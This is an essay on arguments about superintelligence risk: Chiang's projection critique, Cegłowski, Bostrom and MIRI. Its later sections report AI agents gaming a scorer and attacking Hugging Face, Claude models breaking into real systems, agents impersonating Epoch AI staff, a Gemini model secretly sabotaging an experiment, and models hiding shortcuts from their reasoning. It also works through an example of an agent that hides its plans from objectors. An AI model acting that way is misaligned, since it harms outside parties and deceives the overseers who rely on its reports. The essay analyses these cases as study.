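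In the talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski compares believers in superintelligence to children in a tent who mistake their own distorted shadows for a monster. The comparison claims more than a resemblance between the believers and what they fear. Nothing outside the tent helps to make the shadows, so the children would see the same monster whether or not there was a bear in the yard. Cegłowski also lists technical objections, so his case doesn't depend on this comparison. Chiang's case depends much more on projection.

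### The harmless mathematician

Chiang argues that a superintelligence could take many forms. It might be a kindly genie that puts right whatever is wrong with the world, or a mathematician absorbed in theorems so abstract that no human could follow them. Bostrom would agree that both are possible, since the orthogonality thesis allows almost any goal. But he and Chiang disagree about whether a machine with a harmless goal would itself be harmless.

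Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who took AI risk seriously, published the best-known reply to Chiang, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog Slate Star Codex in January 2018. He did not discuss the mathematician, but his readers did. One of them, MrBubu, wrote that if he cared only about proving theorems and were powerful enough, he would rebuild the atoms of other people's bodies into part of his own brain to prove better theorems.

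Bostrom's pi-calculating machine illustrates instrumental convergence, in which machines with very different goals all seek resources because resources help them achieve those goals. Suppose a machine is built to prove as many theorems as possible, and each theorem takes 1,000 hours of processor time. With 100 processors it proves 876 theorems a year, and with 1,000 it proves 8,760. More processors always mean more theorems, so the machine always has a reason to acquire more. This holds even if Chiang would consider the theorems useless and abstract.

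The reasoning applies only to a machine that makes plans about the world, though. A program that only searches for proofs and has no model of where processors come from cannot plan to get more of them, however good it is at mathematics.

A bounded task also changes the result. Suppose someone asks the machine to prove one conjecture on one computer by Friday and then stop. More computers might help it before it has the proof, but not after. If it has a 90% chance of success on its own computer and would have a 95% chance with ten more, a machine that maximizes only its chance of success will take the ten. But if a proof is worth 100 points and the designers subtract 10 for taking extra hardware, its expected score is 90 points if it stays put and 85 if it expands, so it won't expand. The designers therefore have to limit the effort as well as the output, as Bostrom's example of a machine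 that makes 32 paperclips and never stops checking them shows. With such limits, a prover need not seek the world's resources.

So Chiang is right that a superintelligent mathematician could be harmless, but only some machines that fit his description would be. The genie may gather as many resources as the open-ended prover, but it is safe because its goal includes the welfare of the people who need those resources.

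Another of Alexander's readers, Peter, pointed out that a harmless prover in one laboratory doesn't prevent a dangerous AI in another. And petealexharris thought the phrase "with equal justification" defeated Chiang's argument, since someone who considers a billion forms equally likely has no grounds for expecting most of them to be safe. Even if only one form in twenty were dangerous, and people built twenty systems, each picked at random, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one was dangerous.

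In practice, companies choose which systems to build and customers choose which to buy, so the odds of getting a dangerous one could be better or worse than if the choice were random. One dangerous system among twenty could also do only as much harm as the other nineteen, and the people around them, allowed. Still, if we really know nothing about what a superintelligence would be like, we have good reason to distrust Musk's strawberry fields as a forecast. But that ignorance is a poor reason to stop worrying, because it also means we don't know that a superintelligence would be safe.

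### Who was afraid first

Alexander's main historical objection was that the fear did not come from Silicon Valley. He credited the theory to Bostrom, at Oxford, and to Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. He added that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking had endorsed it before the tycoons did.

Others who had no startups had the worry much earlier. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we give a machine a purpose and cannot interfere with it afterward, we had better be sure it is the purpose we really want. Wiener was describing most of the misalignment problem before Silicon Valley had its name. I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

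This refutes the claim that founders invented the ruthless machine by modeling it on themselves, but Chiang did not quite make that claim. He wrote about what Silicon Valley comes up with when it tries to imagine superintelligence, and an idea can start in one place and catch on in another for different reasons. Many stories about AI were available in the 2010s. Perhaps founders took up the one about unlimited growth because growth was about the only thing they knew, and then paid to spread it. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, which the digital art organization Rhizome published a month before Chiang's essay, called Bostrom the "court philosopher" of billionaires such as Musk and Peter Thiel. It also described the paperclip scenario as a horror story about accumulation and credited that observation to others, so the reading was already in circulation.

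Rhizome's essay, however, poses a problem for the self-portrait theory. It contrasts Bostrom's machine with the androids of the novelist Philip K. Dick, which usually stand in for human beings. Bostrom's machine is a black box whose logic no human could understand, and the essay says it does not reflect humanity at all. A few lines later, the essay interprets the same machine as the repressed self-knowledge of rich countries. If a machine like us and one utterly unlike us can both be read as self-portraits, then any imagined machine can be.

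The weaker theory, that Silicon Valley *selected* the idea because it felt familiar, fits the dates. It would explain why Musk believes in the danger, but not why Turing or Wiener did. It also doesn't affect how good their reasons were.

### Who is afraid now

By 2026 the fear had spread far beyond the technology industry. That September, Quinnipiac University asked Americans: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Some 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concluded from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk. But someone can be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen and still think it very unlikely.

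Roser also compared five surveys of randomly selected respondents and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, while 9% were more excited than concerned. In October Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society, and 17% chose "extremely bad" against 2% for "extremely good". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a late September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. But a person can give any of these answers while thinking about jobs or deepfakes, so they are weak evidence about fear of a superintelligence.

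Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about human survival. Even respondents who were concerned about survival worried more about people misusing AI. Cegłowski wanted his audience to worry about much the same thing.

AI researchers also take the extreme risk seriously, though they give it lower odds than the public debate might suggest. In late 2023, Katja Grace and several colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When the question mentioned human inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. About 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, so those with strong opinions may have been more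 likely to answer, and views may have changed in the three years since.

None of this shows where the idea came from. The 2026 polls could look the same even if Silicon Valley had invented the idea in 2010 and frightened everyone else with it. Most respondents probably heard about the danger from the news, from films or from the billionaires Chiang had in mind.

The polls are more useful against another claim, that only someone with a monopolist's habits would find a ruthless machine believable. A retired teacher who tells a pollster she is very concerned has no scorched-earth growth strategy to project. She may well have dealt with ruthless companies as a customer or an employee, and suspect that a machine built by one would be ruthless too. That would be an inference from experience, possibly a mistaken one, rather than projection.

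The pattern of opinion doesn't fit a simple self-portrait either. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals who were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. If admiration for hard-driving business produced the fear, we would expect something closer to the opposite. The critics could find more support in a Gallup finding described by Gault (2026) in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. Wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". But those countries have both more capitalism and more AI, so people there could have learned their fear from either.

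### When the origin of a belief counts against it

Suppose the critics are right that Musk fears a ruthless machine only because he is ruthless. Concluding that the machine is therefore no threat would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim false because of where it came from. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is no evidence that the room is at 20 degrees, but the room may be at that temperature anyway, and someone with a working thermometer could find out.

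A belief's origin sometimes affects whether it is justified. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Guy Kahane reduced arguments that appeal to a belief's origin to two premises. The first identifies what caused the belief. The second holds that this cause is "off-track", meaning that it does not follow the truth, as the stuck thermometer does not follow the temperature. If both premises hold, the belief is unjustified unless the person has other support for it, though it could still be true.

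Debunking a fear can remove it as evidence of danger, but that doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before anyone considered the fear. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would be dangerous, then learns that a famous founder is afraid of it. If founders are twice as likely to be afraid when the danger is real, the odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability rises to about 18%. Five founders who had each reached that view independently would raise it to about 78%. If it then turns out that all five are afraid because of their temperament, and would be afraid whether or not the danger was real, their fear carries no information and the probability returns to 10%.

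This correction is worthwhile because people often treat the alarm of rich and successful technologists as evidence, and the critics have given a reason to give five alarmed billionaires less weight than five independent witnesses. But the 10% estimate did not come from that alarm, and anyone who reached it by working through Bostrom's four steps still has to examine those steps.

Kahane's second premise is also less secure here than it looks. Unlike children in a tent, who have no influence over what is in the yard, the founders of AI companies decide what to build, how fast, and what to reward it for. If ruthless people are building the machine they expect to be ruthless, their temperament may be quite a good guide to the outcome. One of Alexander's commenters, yodelyak, thought this was the real connection between Chiang's two subjects, since the companies most likely to build a runaway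 AI were those that cared about almost nothing except money. On that view, the projection argument, if it works, is a reason to worry more.

Alexander objected to the diagnosis of projection itself, which Chiang had applied to all of Silicon Valley. He wrote on Slate Star Codex that in his psychiatric practice he is reluctant to call anything projection unless he knows the patient very well. He described amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must unconsciously hate them herself, and are then astonished to learn that the husband is abusing them.

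Alexander then parodied Chiang's method to show how easy it is to use. In one parody, Einstein imagined stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists like him help science departments suck up money that should go to the humanities, and Watson and Crick imagined two intertwined molecules because they worked closely together. In the other, global warming must be a projection of celebrities' own moral failings, because many celebrities speak out about it and some terrible things go on in Hollywood.

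The parodies show that the method can't distinguish real things from imaginary ones, since it explains away black holes, DNA and climate change as readily as superintelligence. But they are funny partly because everyone knows that the physicists and climate scientists had measurements, whereas in 2018 nobody had measured a superintelligence. Asking what shaped the imagination is more reasonable when a belief rests mainly on imagination. Alexander admitted that the Hollywood example seemed more absurd only because readers already accepted global warming. A commenter, Not A Random Name, went further and distrusted the whole post because Alexander kept replacing Chiang's argument with a sillier one and refuting that instead.

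Other commenters thought Alexander had misread the essay. One, komponisto, wrote that Chiang's argument "is really about capitalism, not AI". On this reading, Chiang was saying that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that tech billionaires think AI is dangerous. Concluding from this that AI is safe would require assuming that capitalism is safe, and Chiang believes the opposite. Another commenter, danielsodash, thought Chiang had used Musk's fears to examine business and was neutral, or perhaps complacent, about AI.

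This describes most of the essay well, but not all of it. Chiang also writes that we need not worry about DeepMind, Google's AI research division, and should worry instead about how hard it is to run an online business without Google. That is a claim about AI risk, and nothing in the essay's account of capitalism supports it. The headline under which Alexander knew the piece also invited his reading, since it described runaway capitalism, not AI, as the real danger to civilization.

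Later work by the philosopher Amia Srinivasan offers a way to keep the better part of Chiang's argument. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), she doubts that uncovering the history of our ideas undermines them as often as people suppose. Such histories can also show how an idea helps to build and maintain a particular social world. Read this way, Chiang's essay is about what the story of the ruthless machine does for the people who tell it, and it leaves open whether AI is dangerous. One answer is that the story lets an industry discuss unchecked growth as a future engineering problem while regulators leave its present growth unchecked. The story could have this effect even if the machine is as dangerous as Bostrom thinks.

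### A common ancestor in economics

The critics could make a better case by leaving out Musk's psychology and drawing partly on Alexander's own argument. He agreed that corporations and superintelligences are alike because both are optimizers, processes that push relentlessly toward one result. Evolution optimizes for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability. The people at Facebook know that everyone enjoys real friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

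If the likeness is real, nobody needs projection to explain it. But the critics can still point out that much of this notion of an optimizer came from economics. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They proved that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximizing expected utility. Maximizing expected utility means scoring each possible outcome, multiplying each score by the outcome's probability, adding up the results for each action, and choosing the action with the highest total.

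Under this rule, a plan certain to yield nine paperclips is worth 9 to a machine that scores one point per paperclip. A reckless plan with a 1% chance of yielding a million is worth 10,000, so the machine chooses the reckless plan. With dollars in place of paperclips, the same calculation describes the firm in an introductory economics course, which maximizes expected profit and treats everything else as a cost or a constraint.

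*Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, a 2026 essay in the magazine Compact, names von Neumann and Good as the midcentury forerunners of the Singularity, the idea of a sudden technological break after which superhuman intelligence transforms everything. Von Neumann helped develop the economists' model of a rational agent, and Good argued in 1952 that a rational person should maximize expected utility. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine also maximizes expected utility. Alexander's point that the fear began with academics therefore does not undermine this version of the argument, because those academics were using the same model as the business schools.

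A utility function can level off after ten paperclips and still be consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so the mathematics does not require greed. Greed comes from a further assumption that more is always better, which economists call non-satiation. They adopted it because it makes consumers easy to model, and in the paperclip story it becomes a feature of a mind. Chiang's complaint that technologists can't conceive of moderation as a virtue can be roughly restated as an objection to this assumption.

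Compact's essay approaches the same ancestry through Marx. It starts from *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 paper by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. The paper traces debates about AI to 1990s science fiction, particularly that of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Farrell and Shalizi think large language models are more like libraries, markets and bureaucracies than agents in the making, and that a person who consults one is really dealing with the people who wrote all the text it learned from. They place the Singularity two centuries ago, in the Industrial Revolution.

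The essay uses an idea from the Hungarian Marxist Georg Lukács to explain why people see an agent there at all. Lukács used *reification* to mean the process by which a relation between people comes to look like a thing with a life of its own. A coat's price, for example, looks like a property of the coat but depends on what tailors, shippers and shoppers do. The essay argues that people likewise mistake the products of human labor for autonomous beings whose progress they can only accept.

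Its best evidence is what happened to Vinge's prophecy. In 1993 Vinge described four routes to the Singularity: computers might wake up as superhuman minds, networks might wake up together with their users, people might become superhumanly intelligent through closer connections to computers, or they might do so through biology. The last three all involve human beings. According to Compact, the closer connection between people and computers best matches events since 1993, yet the version with autonomous machines displaced the others. The essay argues that this happened because that version hides the human relations most completely, which suits the existing economic order.

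A plainer explanation is that people talk about autonomous machines because they use them. Companies now sell software that works for hours on its own. This doesn't make today's systems superintelligent, but it makes choosing a computer that wakes up from Vinge's four possibilities less arbitrary than it would have seemed in 1993. The essay also contrasts enthusiastic tech leaders with a wary public. Polls confirm that the public is wary, but the 73% of Americans who are concerned about AI systems threatening human survival can hardly see them as only a new kind of library.

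Even if the reification reading is correct and AI is frozen human labor, people could still lose control of it, so the reading is less reassuring than it seems. A bank run is only a relation between people, but no single depositor can stop it. The passage from Lukács that the essay quotes describes a man's own labor becoming something that *controls* him.

Karl Marx made an argument about Darwin similar to Chiang's about superintelligence. In 1862 he wrote to Friedrich Engels that it was remarkable how Darwin had rediscovered English society among the beasts and plants, with its competition, division of labor and struggle for existence. Marx was right about where the idea came from, since Darwin himself said that reading the economist Thomas Malthus had given him the key to natural selection. But the theory was also correct, as biologists established by studying finches, moths and bacteria.

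The origin of natural selection in Malthus's work did help to predict where its followers would go wrong. The Russian naturalist Peter Kropotkin traveled through Siberia expecting to see animals of the same species fighting over scarce food, but he kept finding them helping each other. In *Mutual Aid* (1902) he complained that Darwin's followers had reduced the struggle for existence to a war of each against all. He didn't refute natural selection, but he found cooperation that people who had learned their biology from Malthus were likely to overlook.

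For AI, the assumptions to check are that a capable system has a single goal and pursues it without limit. Economists have found these assumptions unreliable for people. Herbert Simon, who helped found both AI and the modern study of organizations, argued in the 1950s that people and firms mostly *satisfice*, meaning that they stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. Machines could fit the economists' model better than people do, because engineers train them by adjusting them to raise a score. But a system trained this way need not maximize that score, or anything else, when people use it, and researchers can only find out whether it does by observing its behavior.

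## Whether an intelligent machine would question its own goal

Chiang thought it odd that a machine could outthink humanity yet never reconsider what it was doing, when nearly every adult has at some point stopped to ask whether their plan was a good idea.

Chiang calls this ability *insight*, a term from psychology for a patient's awareness of their own illness. He thought that most humans have it and animals do not, and that showing insight would be the best test of whether an AI had reached human-level thinking.

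Chiang stopped finding it odd that the imagined machines don't question their goals when he thought of corporations. The people in charge of corporations are presumably capable of insight, he wrote, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and it pushes them to replace their own judgment of what is good with whatever the market decides.

Yet near the end of the essay, Chiang says that a superintelligent AI "ought to realize" that covering the planet in strawberry fields isn't in its own or anyone else's best interests. This is hard to reconcile with his account of corporations, which can be very capable for decades without realizing anything similar. It also assumes that the machine has interests other than growing strawberries. If that is its only goal, the fields are in its interests, and the harm to everyone else would stop it only if it cared about that harm.

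### The butter robot and the roommate

Cegłowski had a similar doubt. In his talk on Idle Words, he rejected the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a brilliant mind can have a very simple goal. He argued that complex minds probably have complex motivations, and that this may be part of what being intelligent means. He recalled a scene from the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which an inventor builds a robot to fetch butter. The robot asks what its purpose is and, when told, stares at its hands in despair. Cegłowski thought a paperclip maximizer would be more likely to write poems about paperclips, or quarrel about them online, than to destroy the universe.

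Cegłowski also described a former roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who did nothing but smoke marijuana and play *World of Warcraft*. He argued that a highly intelligent machine might also lack ambition, and might use its powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies.

The roommate is an awkward example for Cegłowski because he combines a first-rate mind with an unusual goal, which is possible under the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence doesn't produce ambition, there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce kindness. But the roommate does count against instrumental convergence, because he didn't try to get rich first, even though doing so would presumably have let him play more *World of Warcraft*.

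MIRI accepted that humans aren't maximizers and found this encouraging because it suggests that engineers could build advanced systems with limited aims. But it doubted that they would do so by default. It pointed out that maximization is easier to specify than laziness. Companies also have an obvious reason to build systems that solve more problems, and no comparable reason to build the perfect *World of Warcraft* player.

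On complex motivations, MIRI gave the example of a corporation with one simple goal and complicated plans. It added that even complicated goals need not be humane. That seems right, since many of history's cruelest rulers loved their families and had a serious interest in art.

### Three abilities in one word

To leave a party at a reasonable hour, a guest needs to understand other people's intentions well enough to know that the hosts want to go to bed. It also helps if he has enough self-knowledge to realize that he always stays too late. But he may know both and keep talking because he is enjoying himself. He then lacks concern, meaning a willingness to let what he knows change what he does.

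Chiang's "insight" covers understanding intentions, self-knowledge and concern. Intelligence should help with the first two, because both involve getting facts right. But concern isn't a fact that a better reasoner would eventually discover, so a very intelligent machine could lack it, even though reasonable adults often have all three. In psychiatry, too, a patient can be fully aware of an illness and still refuse treatment.

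Corporations, Chiang's example of a lack of insight, often understand their own behavior but lack concern about it. In 1963 the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. The company kept selling it for decades.

### Poetry or a factory

In its reply to Cegłowski, MIRI imagined an agent choosing between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory. The agent judges each plan only by how many paperclips it expects the plan to produce, so it would prefer the factory even if a human had an elaborate argument that poetry is better.

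Suppose such an agent also understands people. Suppose too that poetry would yield 10 paperclips, because a reader might be inspired to make a few, and that the factory would yield a million if nobody interfered. But the agent correctly believes there is a 60% chance that people will object and close the factory after it has made 50,000. Its forecast for the factory therefore drops from a million to 430,000, which is 40% of a million plus 60% of 50,000. The new forecast is more accurate, but the agent still expects far more paperclips from the factory than from poetry.

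Because the agent understands people, it can also consider hiding the factory, which a more ignorant agent would not have thought to do. Hiding it would take effort worth 20,000 paperclips and reduce the chance of an objection to 10%. The hidden factory is worth 885,000 paperclips, more than twice as much as the open one, so knowing what people want makes the agent more secretive without making it kinder.

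The ranking changes only if objections carry weight in the goal itself. Suppose the designers subtract two million points when people object:

| Plan | Paperclips only | Penalty if people object | Penalty if people would object on learning the facts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Write poetry | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Build openly | 430,000 | −770,000 | −770,000 |
| Build in secret | 885,000 | 685,000 | −315,000 |

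A penalty for actual objections makes the open factory a bad plan, but the secret factory then scores highest because people will probably never find out about it. Poetry scores highest only when the penalty also covers objections that people *would* make if they knew the facts, since hiding the factory doesn't reduce those. The penalty also has to be at least about 717,000 points, because below that even the open factory outscores poetry.

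This shows that an agent can understand human objections perfectly and remain unmoved by them, but not that anyone will build such an agent, because its caring only about paperclips is an assumption of the example. Cegłowski could accept every number in the table and still expect real minds to turn out differently.

### What evolution selected people for

Sniffnoy, a commenter on Slate Star Codex, wrote that an AI could know its makers had meant something else and care no more than people care that they aren't maximizing their inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness is roughly how well an organism passes on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives. Natural selection favored a taste for sugar because sugar helped human ancestors survive, and a desire for sex because sex produced children. Millions of people understand this and still drink diet soda and use contraception.

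The comparison with evolution supports the narrow claim that learning what a process shaped you to do doesn't automatically give you a reason to do it. But unlike evolution, a machine's makers have feelings and interests, and a machine with any concern for others would have reason to take them into account.

Some of the best evidence for Cegłowski's view also comes from evolution. It selected only for reproductive success, yet it produced humans who love music, worry about justice and play computer games. Training that rewards a single score might likewise produce a mind with many motives.

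Chiang's argument depends on something like this. An executive who reconsiders her career after missing her daughter's birthday is weighing ambition against the love she already had for her. If she had wanted nothing but promotion, stepping back would only have helped her find a faster route to it. A machine with a single goal would likewise have nothing to weigh that goal against. Questioning its goal would do good only if the machine had other motives, including some that people share.

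### Cheating with the rules in mind

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a task by a route the designers did not intend. In older cases, the program plainly didn't understand what they intended. In 2016, for example, OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. The program had no concept of a race, and it went around in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the course.

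Language models usually understand such things. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described models that had cheated on programming tasks, for example by tampering with the software that timed them. When asked afterward, a model could acknowledge that the user had not wanted this. Such an answer shows that the model could have worked out the user's wishes, though not that it had them in mind while it was cheating.

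A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated it together, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test. They used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The motive they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

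Within hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat. They then spent much of their effort making the cheating look legitimate, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify obvious cheaters. They called agents that had already seen a forbidden answer "poisoned". They could clearly tell the right way to do the task from the wrong way, but like the agent with the hidden factory, they mostly used this knowledge to avoid being caught. They were nearly always trying to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

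The agents also did things that a simple maximizer would not do. Some deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. At least one agent judged the attack on Hugging Face to be malicious and stayed out of it. These motives are more varied than those of a paperclip maximizer, as Cegłowski expected, but they did not protect Hugging Face, roughly as MIRI had warned.

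The investigators studied almost nothing outside a single week, and they could not question the main model involved. They relied heavily on the reasons the agents wrote down, which may not have been their actual reasons for acting.

### Four break-ins

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information in a fictional scenario. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

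In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and then got into a security company's live database. Throughout, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. To find out whether it could have known otherwise, researchers showed fresh copies of the model each response it had received from the systems around it, separately. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be likely signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly recognized such signs in only 1% of its actions.

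Researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero. Evidence that the situation was real had grown in the meantime, so Anthropic concluded that the model was interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

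Stronger evidence that the target was real did little to stop the model. When researchers edited the record just before the decisive step to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went outside its assigned environment in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. When they added a line stating outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, it never went ahead by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This suggests the model wasn't wholly indifferent to real harm, but it seems to have treated any uncertainty about whether the target was real as permission to continue.

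Researchers also tried something like the blunt word from a friend that Chiang recommended. They inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to leave alone any system its task had not named. The model never stopped without this reminder, stopped 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the message, and stopped 90% of the time when the message came immediately before its next action.

A second Claude model, built for internal research, came closer to the self-knowledge that Chiang had in mind. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. Anthropic's researchers later suggested to it that it had been explaining away inconvenient results, and asked whether this was biased. It conceded the bias at least partly in every answer and fully in 60% of them. These results are impressive but hard to interpret, because the question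 was leading and a model that tends to agree with people might have conceded the bias without recognizing it.

Researchers also asked this model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it said that it would not attack real targets. In 210 of those 225, it still carried on with the task, usually after arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. The refusal and the action can be consistent, since someone can sincerely refuse to shoot a person and still fire at what he takes to be a dummy. But the same model judged 66% of the evidence to be real when it looked at each piece separately, compared with 31% while it was working on the task.

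### Motives learned from human writing

None of these systems resembles the agent in the table, which gives every plan a single score and always chooses the plan with the highest. The human writing that language models learn from contains poetry, apologies, arguments about ethics and many accounts of people who regretted their actions. Further training then rewards the models for being useful, and often for finishing tasks. This mix is unlikely to produce a single clean goal.

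The Anthropic incidents contain a good deal of evidence for gentler motives. The internal research model eventually recognized the name of a real company and ended its attack, though in replays from that point it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When researchers changed its instructions to let it give up without penalty if something had broken, it always quit the exercise within four turns of losing its original target. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to go ahead when there were clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

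Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had goals of its own beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done. When researchers recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, Anthropic's newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, which is still too often but an improvement on Mythos 5's rate of roughly 80%.

Google's tests suggest the same thing. *Gram* (2026) placed earlier Gemini models in 17 simulated work situations that gave them an incentive to sabotage something, and they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Many of those cases came from what the study calls overeagerness, in which a model pursued a role or task too enthusiastically. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the newer Gemini 4 Argon never sabotaged safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, although in rare cases during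 training it had tried to game its grading. A machine planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would also pass such a test, so a clean result can't establish a model's goals, but it is still some encouraging evidence.

Argon did much worse in a different test. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the research company Trajectory Labs told Argon agents never to stop or give up, then asked them for the official answers to mathematics questions that did not exist. About 40 agents began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark. They sent 487 messages over three hours, posing as Epoch AI staff in some of them. When the testers substituted a copy of the site, some agents noticed and went looking for the real one because they expected to find the answers there. Mythos 5, by contrast, had carried on while insisting that nothing was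 real.

The two Argon results are compatible because Google was looking for a model that would work against its makers, while Trajectory Labs was looking for one that would go too far on their behalf. METR (2026) had drawn a similar distinction in a progress report that June. It reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

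The main model responsible for the Hugging Face attack was very unlike Cegłowski's idle roommate. Investigators nicknamed it the "highly-persistent internal model". Developers aren't trying to build idle artificial minds, though such minds may be possible.

### When the machine says no

If machines can criticize their own conduct, training might strengthen the habit, but it can also damage it. Dragan and Popa described a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone reading its reasoning might have thought that it was also taking shortcuts 61% less often.

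A machine that questions its instructions may also reach an answer its users don't like. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes tests in which models worked as research assistants in an AI laboratory and objected to the experiment they were running. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the values the experiment needed with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but said so.

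This complicates Chiang's proposal, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did much of what he wanted from the strawberry picker. It considered its assignment, decided it was a bad idea and declined to carry it out. But it also deceived the people who gave it the task. Nobody would object to a machine refusing to destroy civilization for strawberries, but one that secretly overrules its users whenever it disagrees with them is safe only as long as its judgment is good, and they may not find out in time if it isn't. If it refused openly, they could argue with it or give the job to someone else.

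So the evidence supports Chiang's insight mainly as knowledge. Present-day models can usually tell what people intended, and they can often describe what is wrong with their own behavior when asked. They also show some concern about it, more than the paperclip story would predict, but during a task, completing it often takes priority over that concern. Chiang's comparison with corporations describes these machines better than his expectation that a clever enough mind would stop and think, because a company can also carry on doing something that many of its employees know is wrong.

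## Why clever people might be the wrong judges of the argument

Chiang expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to notice when its plan had become absurd, but Cegłowski was not confident that intelligent people would do the same. He said many people who fear superintelligence are "freakishly smart", and he suspected this was part of the problem. Someone who is good at following arguments can follow a long one, plausible at every step, to a conclusion that most people would refuse to consider. So he treated an irresistible argument for a very strange conclusion as a reason for caution.

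Cegłowski described himself as easily persuaded. When he lived in Vermont in his twenties, he often drove an hour home through dark forest after an evening flight, listening to Art Bell interview conspiracy theorists on the radio. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. In the talk on Idle Words, he said AI scenarios give him the same feeling.

### Learning not to listen

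Cegłowski later recognized his problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay by Scott Alexander, who went on to write the best-known reply to Chiang. When Alexander was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too, as he did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other crackpots, who were almost as convincing as Velikovsky but contradicted one another. Noah's flood, for example, could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he stopped trying and accepted what professors of archaeology believed.

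In the version he reposted on Slate Star Codex, Alexander suggests that most people protect themselves by never letting anyone talk them into a belief that sounds weird. A very clever engineer may not have learned to do this, because nobody has ever argued him into something he regretted. He thinks this might help explain a study he heard about, which found that terrorists were disproportionately well-off and college-educated, and that many were engineers.

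That is thin evidence that cleverness makes people more susceptible to the argument. Selection could also explain what Cegłowski noticed. The believers he came across were the ones who wrote books and won debates, and such people tend to be clever whatever they believe. To show that cleverness was responsible, someone would have to present the same argument to clever and ordinary people and compare how many in each group accepted it.

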